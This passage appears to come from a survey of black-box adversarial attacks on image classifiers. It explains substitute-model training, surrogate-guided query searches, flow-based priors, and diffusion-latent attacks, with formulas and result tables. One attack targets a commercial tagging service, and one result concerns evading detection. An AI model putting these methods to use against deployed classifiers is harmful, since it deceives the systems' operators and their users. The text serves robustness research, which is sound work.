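NatADiff transfers well partly because it puts visible features of the wrong class into the picture. Any classifier may respond to these features, but so may a person. A burger with a banana next to it raises the same problem as the church with a new tower in Zhao and colleagues' work. A shark lying on sand is different because only the surroundings suggest another class. NatADiff's combined prompt names the wrong class itself but doesn't specify how to show it, so the generator may produce a banana, a yellow bun or a kitchen.

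Choosing a wrong class similar to the true one makes its features less conspicuous but can make the true label unclear. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, for example, and a dog with features of two similar breeds may have no clear label. Collins and colleagues intend the picture to still show the true class to a person, but the attack only checks whether the surrogate gives the wrong answer. When a picture fails that check, the next attempt contains more of the wrong class, so the pictures that need the most attempts are the most likely to lose their true label.

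Visible artefacts can also raise the success rate. When Collins and colleagues used ViT-H as the surrogate with random wrong classes, the images fooled the other eight classifiers 70.0% of the time, the highest transfer rate in their study. These images had visible artefacts, and their FID from ordinary ImageNet photographs was 88.0, compared with 53.9 for similar classes. The researchers acknowledge that the artefacts inflated the success rate.

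They also claim that NatADiff's images are closer to natural mistakes, as measured by FID from ImageNet-A. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this holds for random wrong classes (77.3 against 92.4 for plain guidance). For similar classes, which transferred better, NatADiff's images were slightly further away (95.9 against 92.7).

Other attacks show the same conflict between success rate and image quality. Huang and Tang found that stronger guidance raised ScoreAdv's success rate, but guidance that was too strong degraded the images. In the 2026 tests in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, the APA variant that transferred best had the worst FID of the unrestricted attacks.

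### Training a substitute on the victim's answers

An attacker who can't find a suitable surrogate can train one. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2017) established this approach. The attacker sends images to the victim, records its outputs, and trains a substitute classifier to give the same outputs. The attacker then uses white-box attacks on the substitute to make adversarial images to try on the victim.

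An attacker can reuse a trained substitute on many images, which reduces the number of queries per image. If training takes 150,000 queries, that works out to 150 per image for 1,000 photographs and 1.5 for 100,000. The 150,000 queries would cost about $360 at the price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted. The attacker can also use the substitute to attack images that the victim has never processed, even after losing access to the victim.

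The victim's answers only show how it behaves on the images sent. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, point out that a substitute trained on few answers has its decision boundary in the wrong place, so images that cross it may not cross the victim's. They instead train a generator to produce images close to the victim's boundary and search its output for the nearest image of another class. But they can't compute the victim's gradient during that training, so they use a substitute to estimate where the boundary is, and errors in the substitute can still misdirect the attack.

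Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, first train the substitute on generated images so that they need fewer answers from the victim. They use Stable Diffusion to produce 200,000 pictures per dataset from prompts of the form "a photo of a church", and the class name in each prompt serves as the picture's label. Then they send some of the pictures to the victim and continue training on its answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, the substitute reached 80.6% accuracy before receiving any answers and about 82% with 5,000. Most of its accuracy therefore comes from the generator, which makes it closer to an independent classifier for the same classes than to a copy of the victim.

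The study's abstract gives an attack success rate of 98.68% and a query budget one hundredth that of earlier methods, but these figures come from different experiments. The 98.68% is for CIFAR-10, with 150,000 queries and a victim model that returned its confidences. The earlier attacks in that comparison had the same query budget, and the best of them reached 56.83%. When the victim returned only labels, the success rate fell to 70.79%, compared with 55.43% for the best earlier attack.

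The figure of one hundredth comes from CIFAR-10 tests of how accurately the substitute classifies images, in which Shi and colleagues used 5,000 queries and gave earlier methods up to 500,000. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have more classes, they used 150,000 and 200,000 queries, only 13 and 10 times fewer than the 2 million they gave earlier methods. A smaller budget also makes the attack less successful. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 68.79% with 10,000 queries and 99.32% with 200,000.

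In the table that contains the 98.68%, each of the new method's six success rates on CIFAR-100 is exactly 1.00 point higher than the corresponding rate on CIFAR-10. The same is true of DFME, an earlier method. This pattern is unexplained, and separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce it, so the CIFAR-100 results need checking and the 98.68% needs independent confirmation.

The method needs no real photographs, but the attacker must know the victim's class names, generate the 200,000 pictures, and obtain the victim's answers. Results are best when those answers include confidences. Shi and colleagues measured attack success only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using noise that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. An attacker could in principle use such a substitute to guide NatADiff or Natural Color Fool, but Shi and colleagues didn't test whether the substitute would be accurate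 enough to make natural adversarial images that transfer.

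## Attack priors trained in advance

The attacks in this section combine transfer with query search. A transfer attack can't recover if the surrogate's gradient points the wrong way, while a query search can correct its mistakes but wastes most of its queries. In the combined attacks, the attacker starts with a guess about where adversarial changes lie and uses queries only to adapt it to the victim. The simplest version uses a surrogate's gradient as the guess, and more elaborate versions train a generative model beforehand.

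### Tilting random directions towards a surrogate's gradient

P-RGF, which Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, estimates the victim's gradient from one-sided differences, much as ZOsignSGD does. But it tilts every random direction towards the surrogate's gradient. If $v$ is that gradient scaled to length 1, each direction is

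$$u_k=\sqrt{\lambda}\,v+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to $v$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the search relies on the surrogate, and at $\lambda=1$ it uses nothing else.

The best weight depends on how well the surrogate agrees with the victim. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine between $v$ and the victim's gradient, $d$ the number of pixel values and $q$ the number of directions per estimate. Cheng and colleagues choose the weight that minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, ignoring its length:

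$$\lambda^*=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\alpha^2\le\frac{1}{d+2q-2}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(d+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2dq-\alpha^4d(d+2q-2)-1} & \text{in between}\\[8pt] 1 & \text{if }\alpha^2\ge\frac{2q-1}{d+2q-2}.\end{cases}$$

The attacker doesn't know $\alpha$ but can estimate it with few extra queries. One extra query gives the slope of the victim's score along $v$. Dividing this slope by the length of the victim's gradient gives $\alpha$. To estimate the length, the attack measures the slope along ten random directions. The squared slope along a random direction is on average $1/d$ of the gradient's squared length, so the attack averages the ten squared slopes, multiplies by $d$ and takes the square root. The length changes slowly, so the attack re-estimates it only every ten steps.

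For a 224 by 224 image and 50 directions, $\lambda^*$ reaches 1 at a cosine of 0.026. Above that, P-RGF uses the surrogate's gradient unchanged and skips the queries, which makes sense because random directions add so little. If the surrogate's cosine is 0.1, also measuring 50 random directions could raise it to about 0.102. At a cosine of 0.02, $\lambda^*$ is only about 0.025, and the random part of each direction dominates.

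Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and at most 10,000 queries per image. They limited the Euclidean size of the change to the equivalent of roughly 8/255 per pixel value. The table gives average queries per success, and every variant in it succeeded on at least 97.7% of images.

| Directions | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
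| Random | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| Random, on a coarse grid | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| Tilted towards the surrogate | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Tilted, on a coarse grid | 649 | 250 | 232 |

The coarse grid is a 50 by 50 pattern enlarged to the size of the image, which leaves 7,500 values to search. On VGG-16 it helps almost as much as the surrogate and requires no second classifier.

The surrogate is most useful at the start of an attack. Cheng and colleagues found that its gradient agreed less with the victim's as the attack went on, so later steps depended more on queries. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) describes a search along several directions, chosen because part of the surrogate responds to them most strongly. This may need fewer queries than a search over smooth, low-frequency patterns, but only if the surrogate and the victim are similar enough.

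### A surrogate attack in a handful of queries

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, argue that earlier attacks of this kind are more complicated than they need to be. Their own method, GFCS, doesn't estimate the victim's gradient at all:

1. It computes the surrogate's gradient for the margin between the victim's top two classes and moves the image a fixed distance along it. If the victim's margin score rises, the attack keeps the new image and repeats this step.
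2. If the score doesn't rise, the attack tries the opposite direction, and then the gradients of any other surrogates.
3. If none of these helps, it gives each of a surrogate's class scores a random weight between −1 and 1 and uses the gradient of the weighted sum. It keeps drawing new weights until a step helps, then returns to the surrogate's ordinary gradient.

The random weights work better than random pixels because they produce only changes that the surrogate responds to. An ImageNet surrogate has 1,000 class scores, so these directions span at most 1,000 dimensions, compared with 268,203 pixel values in an Inception-v3 input. If the victim's gradient lay entirely in that smaller space, a random direction there would have a cosine with the gradient about 16 times as large as a random direction in pixel space would.

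With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, and the same size limit and query cap as in the P-RGF tests, GFCS gave these results on 2,000 photographs that each victim had classified correctly:

| Victim | Median queries | Success rate | Success rate without step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.9% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.9% | 75.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.6% | 38.3% |

With four surrogates, the median for Inception-v3 fell to 9 queries. These figures are the best argument for keeping a surrogate, since most images needed far fewer than the 100 queries that Song, Go and Jung allow.

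However, the test conditions favoured the attack. The surrogate and all three victims were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and ResNet-50, which took the fewest queries, is a shallower version of the surrogate. Lord and colleagues interpret the low query counts as evidence that these networks have learned similar functions. They take no position on whether a real attacker would have both a surrogate and the victim's scores.

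They also found that much of the apparent progress in this line of work comes from differences in settings. When they ran P-RGF with the default settings of ODS-RGF, a newer method, its median query count on ResNet-50 fell from 62 to 16, lower than ODS-RGF's 33.

### AdvFlow and the distribution of ordinary images

*AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) needs no surrogate. It trains a normalising flow, a network that converts a list of random numbers into an image with the same number of values and can run exactly in reverse. Training adjusts the network until running it in reverse on ordinary images produces lists that look like draws from a normal distribution. This training uses only unaltered images and no classifier.

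To attack a photograph $x$, the method runs the flow $f$ in reverse to find the photograph's latent $z_0$, then looks for a shift $\mu$ that moves nearby latents towards misclassified images. It minimises

$$J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\Big[\ell\big(\Pi\big(f(z_0+\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big)\big)\Big],\qquad \ell(x')=\max\Big(0,\ \log F_y(x')-\max_{c\ne y}\log F_c(x')\Big).$$

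Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its strength, and $\Pi$ clips every pixel value to within 8/255 of the original. The loss $\ell$ is the negative of the margin score, computed from log confidences, and it stays at zero once the victim misclassifies the image.

Since the attacker can't compute the gradient of $J$, AdvFlow applies NES to the latent. At each step it draws 20 noise patterns $\varepsilon_k$, submits the 20 resulting images, and rescales their losses to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It then updates

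$$\mu\leftarrow\mu-\frac{a}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\hat\ell_k\,\varepsilon_k,$$

where $\hat\ell_k$ are the rescaled losses and $a=0.02$ is the step size. A budget of 10,000 queries allows 500 such steps.

Flows are expensive to run on large, varied images, so for ImageNet Dolatabadi and colleagues trained theirs on 64 by 64 pixel versions. The attack computes the change at that size, enlarges it and adds it to the full photograph. They also ran the attack using a flow with random weights that they had never trained:

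| Victim | Trained flow, success rate | Trained flow, average queries | Untrained flow, success rate | Untrained flow, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 87.5% | 1,516 | 97.8% | 375 |
| VGG-16 | 97.5% | 1,239 | 99.4% | 300 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 1,501 | 98.4% | 371 |

Training made the attack less successful and about four times slower. The averages cover only images on which every attack in a comparison succeeded, so the two sets of images differ slightly. The dimension argument may explain why training didn't speed up the search. A flow's latent has as many values as its image, so training doesn't reduce the number of values to search. Training makes the changes follow the structure of the photograph, and those changes are apparently less efficient at misleading an ordinary classifier.

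Training did make the images harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, Dolatabadi and colleagues tested a detector that checks whether an image produces unusual features inside the classifier. It ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than an unattacked one 99.5% of the time for the untrained flow and 66.9% for the trained one, where guessing would give 50%. The difference was smaller on SVHN, a set of house-number digits, at 74.7% and 64.7%, and the trained flow's images there were slightly easier to catch with another detector.

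AdvFlow also did well against a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial noise. With a trained flow, it succeeded on 57.2% of images, compared with 34.0% for NATTACK, a similar search without a flow.

The flow can be trained on data other than the victim's. When Dolatabadi and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100 and attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier, the success rate fell only from 99.4% to 98.7%, although the average number of queries rose from 950 to 1,198. AdvFlow is therefore a borderline case under the exclusion of attack priors, for the same reason as Zhao and colleagues' generator.

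### Priors that learn what misleads a classifier

CGAttack also uses a flow, but this one generates the change to a photograph instead of the photograph itself. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, train it to produce changes that mislead surrogates. For a photograph $x$ and a change $\delta$ within the size limit, the target distribution is

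$$P(\delta\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\big(-\kappa\,\ell_s(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\ell_s$ is a loss like AdvFlow's, computed on a surrogate, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the distribution favours misleading changes. Changes beyond the limit have probability zero. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between this target and the flow's own output. It would be natural to train on finished adversarial images, but Feng and colleagues considered them too slow to produce in the necessary numbers. They use random changes instead and let the surrogates score them.

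The flow turns normally distributed random numbers into changes. Feng and colleagues assume that this conversion is similar for different classifiers, so they keep it fixed during the attack and use queries to adjust only the mean and spread of the random numbers for each photograph. An evolution strategy does this by submitting a batch of changes and shifting the distribution towards those that worked best. Restricting the changes to smooth, low-frequency patterns further reduces the number of values to search.

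Feng and colleagues tested CGAttack on 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, using three surrogates for each victim. They allowed up to 10,000 queries per image and a maximum change of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. CGAttack succeeded on 97.3% to 100% of images and averaged 77 to 210 queries, depending on the victim. The median for VGG-16 was 1, so the attack usually succeeded with the first image it submitted. SignHunter, which uses no surrogate, succeeded on every image and averaged 219 to 316 queries. Part of CGAttack's advantage may come from the averages leaving out the few hard images on which it failed.

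An attacker may not know what data the victim's developers used. Feng and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by training the surrogates on different images from the victim's, or even on different classes. Averaged over four victims, the mean number of queries per success was:

| Surrogates' training data | CGAttack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|
| Same images as the victim | 53 | 189 |
| Different images of the same classes | 100 | 162 |
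| Images of different classes | 121 | 149 |

SignHunter's figures vary because the victim models also had to differ. Feng and colleagues emphasise that CGAttack's success rate hardly fell, but its lead in queries shrank from 72% to 19%. They also attacked Imagga, a commercial image-tagging service, with a limit of 500 queries. CGAttack removed the top three labels from 17 of 20 photographs, and SimBA, which needs no preparation, did so for 14, a difference too small to show that the prior helped.

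MCGAttack uses the victim's answers to update the generator itself. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) describes two phases. First, the attacker trains a generator on many attack tasks, so that it learns which changes to a given photograph are likely to mislead a classifier. This is meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to a new task from only a little new data. The attacker can then use the generator's output directly, as a transfer attack, or combine it with a query-based attack. In the combined attack, the queries also update the generator, so its changes gradually become better suited to the victim. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, where the method is listed as MCG, it was the most efficient score-based attack, although the two studies share an author.

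DifAttack, published in 2024, trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images. An autoencoder condenses an image into a set of features and rebuilds the image from them. According to Song, Go and Jung, the training separates the features that determine how an image looks from those that mislead a classifier. During the attack, DifAttack keeps the visual features fixed and uses queries to adjust only the adversarial ones. The training pairs come from attacks on surrogates, so the autoencoder may learn to isolate weaknesses that the victim doesn't share.

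### The cost of preparation and the limits on size

The four trained priors differ in how much the attacker has to know about classifiers before the first query:

| Attack | What the attacker trains | Training material | What the queries adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | A flow that generates images | Unaltered images | The latent of the photograph |
| CGAttack | A flow that generates changes | Random changes scored by surrogates | The mean and spread of the flow's input |
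| MCGAttack | A generator of changes | Attack tasks on surrogates | The generator |
| DifAttack | An autoencoder | Pairs of clean and adversarial images | The adversarial features |

AdvFlow's training data is the easiest to obtain, because any large collection of similar photographs will do. The other three require at least one suitable surrogate, so the attacker must still find a classifier that resembles the victim. An attacker who has one could also run GFCS, which needs no further training. CGAttack's low query counts therefore don't by themselves justify the extra training, and the tests of the two methods differ too much in images and size limits to show which is more efficient.

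Query counts also leave out the computation needed to train the prior. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained AdvFlow's flow with 350 passes over their training images. This matters less when an attacker reuses a prior on many photographs and victims, but someone testing one classifier on a few pictures would spend most of the computation on training.

For natural adversarial images, the limit on the size of changes is the more serious obstacle. Song, Go and Jung point out that most prior-assisted attacks were designed for norm-bounded changes. CGAttack's flow learns only from changes within the limit, so allowing larger ones would mean training it again. Even then, the objective would not favour fog over large, conspicuous noise.

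AdvFlow applies its limit after the flow has generated an image, so an attacker could remove the limit without retraining. The attack would then search among the images the flow can produce, much as Zhao and colleagues searched with their generator. But adding convincing fog to a full-size photograph of an alligator would take a better image generator than a flow trained on 64 by 64 pictures.

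## Querying the victim inside an image generator

An attacker can download a general-purpose diffusion model, instead of training one, and use it to add convincing fog to a full-size photograph. The model can also replace a trained attack prior. The attacker changes the model's latent instead of the pixels, and the model turns each candidate into a plausible picture before the victim receives it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffAttack as the first attack to use a diffusion model. DiffAttack changes the latent by following a surrogate's gradient, while the attacks below use the victim's outputs.

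### Random search in a small latent

The idea goes back to Zhao and colleagues, who searched at random in thin shells around the original latent. Each round sampled one shell with 5,000 queries, and the next shell lay 0.01 further out.

This takes a great many queries, even though the latent of a handwritten digit has only 64 numbers. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the latents of adversarial digits were on average 1.61 away from the original latent. Reaching that distance takes about 161 shells, or 800,000 queries for one digit.

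Zhao and colleagues describe a faster version, the hybrid shrinking search, which begins with a wide range of distances. If it finds a misclassified picture, it lowers the upper limit to that picture's distance. If it finds none, it raises the lower limit to the middle of the range. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, it tries a few more thin shells in case a closer picture exists. This version was about four times as fast as the original, so it probably still needs about 200,000 queries per digit.

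Both versions assume that a small change to the latent does not change the true label. This assumption is less safe for more accurate classifiers, because fooling them takes larger changes. Fooling a random forest with 90% accuracy took an average latent distance of 1.24, and people in a small pilot study said that 88% of the adversarial digits made for it looked handwritten. They said the same of 71% of the digits made for LeNet, which has 99% accuracy.

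### Nudging the latent between denoising steps

An attacker who can see scores doesn't have to search in every direction. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, by Yuhang Chen and colleagues, applies the score-based pixel searches described earlier to the latent of Stable Diffusion 2.0. The attack needs no surrogate and no training:

1. It encodes the photograph as a latent and inverts the last five of the generator's 20 denoising steps, which gives a noisy latent $z_5$. It also tunes the generator's unprompted input so that denoising $z_5$ would reproduce the photograph.
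2. It searches for a change to $z_5$ that raises the score, using at most $Q$ queries.
3. It denoises the latent by one step, using a prompt that names the true class, and searches again from the result.
4. It repeats the third step until no noise is left, then decodes the final latent.

After each denoising step, the update is

$$z_{t-1}\leftarrow z_{t-1}+\delta_{t-1},\qquad \delta_{t-1}=\mathcal{A}(z_{t-1},S,Q),\qquad \|\delta_{t-1}\|_\infty\le 0.1,$$

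where $\mathcal{A}$ is the search method and $S$ is the logarithm of the victim's confidence in the strongest wrong class. Chen and colleagues tested six search methods: NES, ZOsignSGD, SignHunter, Square Attack, SimBA and Bandits. Bandits is a gradient estimator that carries its estimate over from one update to the next.

The attack runs one search before the first denoising step and one after each of the $T$ steps. Each search uses at most $Q$ queries, so an image takes at most $(T+1)Q$. For $T=5$, that is 360 queries with $Q=60$ and 720 with $Q=120$. Each search stops once the victim misclassifies the decoded latent, so easy images take fewer queries.

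During the search, the attack sends the victim pictures decoded from latents that still contain some noise, because fully denoising every candidate would be slow. The remaining denoising steps can undo a change that worked on the noisy picture, so the attack searches again after each step.

Chen and colleagues compared the repeated searches with a single search that uses all 360 queries on $z_5$ and scores finished pictures. ResNet-50 classified 34.5% of the single search's images correctly, compared with about 22% for the repeated searches. But each of the six repeated searches can move a latent value by up to 0.1, while the single search can do so only once. When they raised the single search's limit to 0.15, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 20.9%, with a slightly better FID. Repeated searching therefore mainly saves computing time.

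### Why a latent takes fewer queries than pixels

Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side of an image by a factor of eight and stores four numbers at each position. For a 224 by 224 image, the latent has 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136 values. (Chen and colleagues don't give the size of their latent, but they measured image quality at 224 by 224, and their settings for Bandits use a grid of size 28.) The image itself has 150,528 values, 48 times as many. Under the square-root rule, the cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{q/d}$ for $q$ directions and $d$ values:

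| Directions tried | Cosine in pixels | Cosine in the latent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.069 |
| 30 | 0.014 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.179 |
| 784 | 0.072 | 0.50 |

ZOsignSGD tries 30 directions in the generator's latent space for each gradient estimate. A pixel search would need to try 1,440 directions for its estimate to have the same cosine similarity to the true gradient. AdvFlow had no such advantage because its latent is as large as the image.

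The rule doesn't specify how far the latent has to move before the label changes, so it can't be used to predict the total number of queries. An attacker can also reduce the number of values without a generator, for example by enlarging a 28 by 28 colour pattern, which has only 2,352 values, to the size of the image. With a generator, changes to the latent appear as textures and shapes instead of coloured blocks. Chen and colleagues didn't run the six searches on pixels with the same budgets, so their results don't show how much the smaller search space helped.

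### Remaining accuracy on eleven victims

Tests of the attack used the ImageNet-compatible set and, as victims, five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which process image patches without convolution or attention. On average, these victims classified 89.4% of the original photographs correctly. The table gives their average accuracy after the attack, in percent. The two middle columns show results with added forms of guidance, explained below.

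| Search method | 360 queries | With runner-up guidance, 365 queries | With prompt search, 665 queries | 720 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3 | 11.7 | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| SignHunter | 22.5 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 14.3 |
| NES | 24.2 | 13.6 | 16.3 | 12.6 |
| Bandits | 26.6 | 15.1 | 18.2 | 16.7 |
| Square Attack | 37.7 | 24.7 | 22.4 | 24.1 |
| SimBA | 79.6 | 65.9 | 55.0 | 70.8 |

ZOsignSGD changed the victim's answer on about 76% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly with 360 queries, and on about 86% with 720. These figures assume that the photographs the victim already got wrong stayed wrong. Three runs with different random seeds gave almost the same averages. The strongest transfer attack in the comparison left accuracy at 17.7%, higher than ZOsignSGD did with 720 queries.

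SimBA does badly because it changes one latent value at a time. With 60 queries, it can change at most 60 of the 3,136 values, each by 0.1, which moves the latent a Euclidean distance of at most 0.77. Changing every value by 0.1 would move it 5.6. SimBA therefore runs out of queries long before it has made all the changes that the limit on each value allows.

The attack worked much better on some victims than on others. After 360 queries with ZOsignSGD, accuracy was 34.3% for ConvNeXt and 33.2% for Swin-B, a transformer, but 10.8% for Inception-v3 and 9.0% for the larger MLP-Mixer. Training against norm-bounded noise gave little protection, as three versions of Inception-v3 trained this way still had accuracies between 12% and 16%.

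Chen and colleagues also varied the number of queries, using ZOsignSGD on ResNet-50 and ViT-B. With one denoising step and 120 queries, the test closest to Song, Go and Jung's limit of 100, the classifiers still labelled 45.8% of images correctly on average. With 1,440 queries, their accuracy fell to 7.4%. Extra queries seem to help more when used for longer searches than for more denoising steps, since accuracy was 18.3% with 600 queries over ten searches and 11.7% with 720 over six.

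### Guidance towards the runner-up class

The denoising steps partly work against the attack. Their prompt names the true class, so each step pulls the latent back towards an ordinary picture of that class. Adaptive-target guidance adds a second prompt to counter this. Before each step, one extra query identifies the runner-up, the wrong class in which the victim has the most confidence. The generator's noise prediction then becomes

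$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+w\,v_y+s\,v_{\tilde y}.$$

As in NatADiff, $\epsilon(z_t)$ is the prediction without a prompt, and $v_y$ and $v_{\tilde y}$ are how the prompts for the true class and the runner-up change it. Chen and colleagues set $w$ to 2.5 and $s$ to 1.5 or 2.5, so the two prompts have equal weight when $s$ is 2.5. For a foggy alligator with "cliff" as the runner-up, the second prompt would make the picture a little more like a cliff. NatADiff fixes the wrong class in advance, whereas this attack can switch to another if the victim's runner-up changes.

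The second prompt helps because a diffusion model contains an implicit classifier. Its noise prediction is proportional to the negative gradient of the log-probability of the noisy latent. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla\log p(\tilde y\mid z_t)=\nabla\log p(z_t\mid\tilde y)-\nabla\log p(z_t)\approx-\frac{v_{\tilde y}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is the variance of the noise in $z_t$. Denoising removes the predicted noise, so adding $v_{\tilde y}$ to the prediction moves the latent towards pictures that the generator associates with the runner-up. The formula holds only approximately here, because the attack has tuned the generator's unprompted input to reproduce the photograph.

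This comes close to using a surrogate, since the attacker follows the gradient of a model that can, in effect, classify images. But the guidance alone is weak. Without a search of the latent, ResNet-50 still classified 85.2% of the pictures correctly and ViT-B 88.8%. Inverting and regenerating a photograph therefore does little to mislead the victim either, and most of the attack's successes come from the search.

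Adding guidance at $s=2.5$ to the search lowered average accuracy by a further 5.6 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the search method and budget. The lowest average accuracy was 6.1%, for ZOsignSGD with 725 queries. Guidance also raised FID by 5.4 to 9.3 and, like NatADiff, can introduce visible features of the wrong class.

### A small change to the prompt

Target-search guidance avoids naming a wrong class. The generator receives its prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the attack looks for a nearby embedding that raises the score. Let $c$ be the original embedding and $\hat z_0(c)$ the finished picture that the generator predicts from the current latent under that embedding. The attack applies ZOsignSGD to the embedding:

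$$\hat g_c=\sum_{k=1}^{60}\frac{S(\hat z_0(c+\eta u_k))-S(\hat z_0(c))}{\eta}\,u_k,\qquad c_{\text{adv}}=c+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat g_c).$$

Here $u_k$ are random patterns, and $\eta$ is both the size of the trial changes and the maximum change allowed to any number in the embedding. The next denoising step uses $c_{\text{adv}}$, and the attack then searches the latent as before. Each step takes 61 extra queries, which brings the total from 360 to 665.

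This lowered average accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7. For a fair comparison, though, the latent search should have 720 queries. Against that baseline, searching the prompt helped SignHunter, Square Attack and SimBA, while ZOsignSGD, NES and Bandits gained more from additional queries on the latent.

It is surprising that 60 directions are enough, because Stable Diffusion 2.0 represents a prompt as 77 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or 78,848 values, for which the square-root rule gives a cosine of only 0.028. The score may be unusually sensitive to the prompt, or almost any change of that size may disrupt the picture enough to help. Testing random changes to the embedding for comparison would distinguish the two explanations.

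Using both kinds of guidance together reduced accuracy to 9.6% on ResNet-50 and 14.1% on ViT-B with 670 queries. Both figures are 3.2 points lower than with the better kind of guidance alone.

### A toy experiment in two dimensions

Chen and colleagues illustrate the pull of the denoising steps with points on a plane instead of images. The points come from three overlapping clusters, one per class, for which the correct noise prediction has an exact formula. The victim is a small neural network and the surrogate a linear classifier. Over 100 starting points, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

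| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Following the surrogate's gradient | 29% |
| NES with 8 queries per step, no guidance | 10% |
| NES with runner-up guidance | 100% |
| NES with a searched prompt | 49% |

Without guidance, each denoising step returned most points to their original cluster. Guidance mattered more than the search for these points, but with images the search accounts for most of the attack's success, and runner-up guidance alone has almost no effect.

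The perfect score is also weak evidence about natural adversarial images. On a plane, there are few ways to fool a classifier other than moving the point towards another cluster. If the victim has learned the three classes well, a point that crosses its boundary will often be more typical of the new class than of the old one, which makes the victim's new prediction reasonable.

### Testing noise patterns with yes-or-no answers

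With decision-based access, the attacker can't tell whether a small change to the latent has helped. AdvDiffEdit, the editor that Wang and Cullina compared with pixel attacks, therefore makes larger random changes and checks whether any of them changes the label. It adds noise to the photograph's latent $z_0$ and lets Stable-Diffusion-style denoising turn the result back into a picture. The strength $t$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise:

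$$z_t=\alpha(t)\,z_0+\sigma(t)\,\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha(t)^2+\sigma(t)^2=1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random pattern. At low strength the picture keeps its details, while at high strength the generator has to invent more of them.

Denoising every candidate fully would be slow, so the attack tests each pattern on a preview. The generator predicts the noise once, as $\hat\varepsilon$, and removes all of it in a single step:

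$$P_t(z_t)=\frac{z_t-\sigma(t)\,\hat\varepsilon(z_t)}{\alpha(t)}.$$

The full loop starts at $t=0.3$ and makes up to five passes:

1. It draws up to 50 noise patterns and submits their previews until the victim misclassifies one.
2. It refines that pattern by trying small random changes in both directions. It keeps a change if the victim still misclassifies the preview and the preview is closer to the original photograph.
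3. It denoises the refined latent fully. If the wrong answer starts to disappear on the way, it weakens the influence of the text prompt.
4. It submits the finished picture and stops if the victim misclassifies it. Otherwise, it begins another pass with less noise, down to a minimum of $t=0.2$.

If none of the 50 patterns works in the first step, the next pass uses more noise and a weaker prompt. The attack stops if an image would need a strength above 0.6.

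Each query in the first step is an independent guess. If one pattern in 50 fools the victim, 50 guesses will find at least one about 64% of the time. The attack does not estimate a gradient, so its chance of success depends on how common misleading patterns are at a given strength.

Wang and Cullina give an informal argument for moving from coarse changes to fine ones. Strong noise covers more varied pictures, so it is more likely to produce a misclassified preview. But full denoising may then restore the correct label. Let $m$ measure how far inside the misclassified region a picture lies, with negative values outside it, and let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest possible difference in $m$ between a preview and the finished picture. Then

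$$m(\text{finished})\ \ge\ m(\text{preview})-\Delta(t),$$

so the finished picture is certain to fool the victim if the preview's margin is at least $\Delta(t)$. With less noise, there is less denoising left to do and $\Delta(t)$ should be smaller, which makes the mistake easier to preserve. (The text says that $\Delta(t)$ doesn't increase with $t$, but the proof needs it not to decrease.) They also prove that a pattern with some margin to spare keeps working at slightly lower strengths. That result concerns one pattern added to one latent, however, whereas each pass of the attack draws new patterns.

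The attack succeeded on 96.8% of images against ResNet-50, with about 1,000 queries per image. The default settings allow 50 queries for guesses and 50 for refinement in each of five passes, or about 500 in all, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A separate test of the maximum strength shows where the successes come from:

| Maximum strength | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
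| Success rate without refinement | 5.6% | 35.5% | 75.4% | 97.3% |
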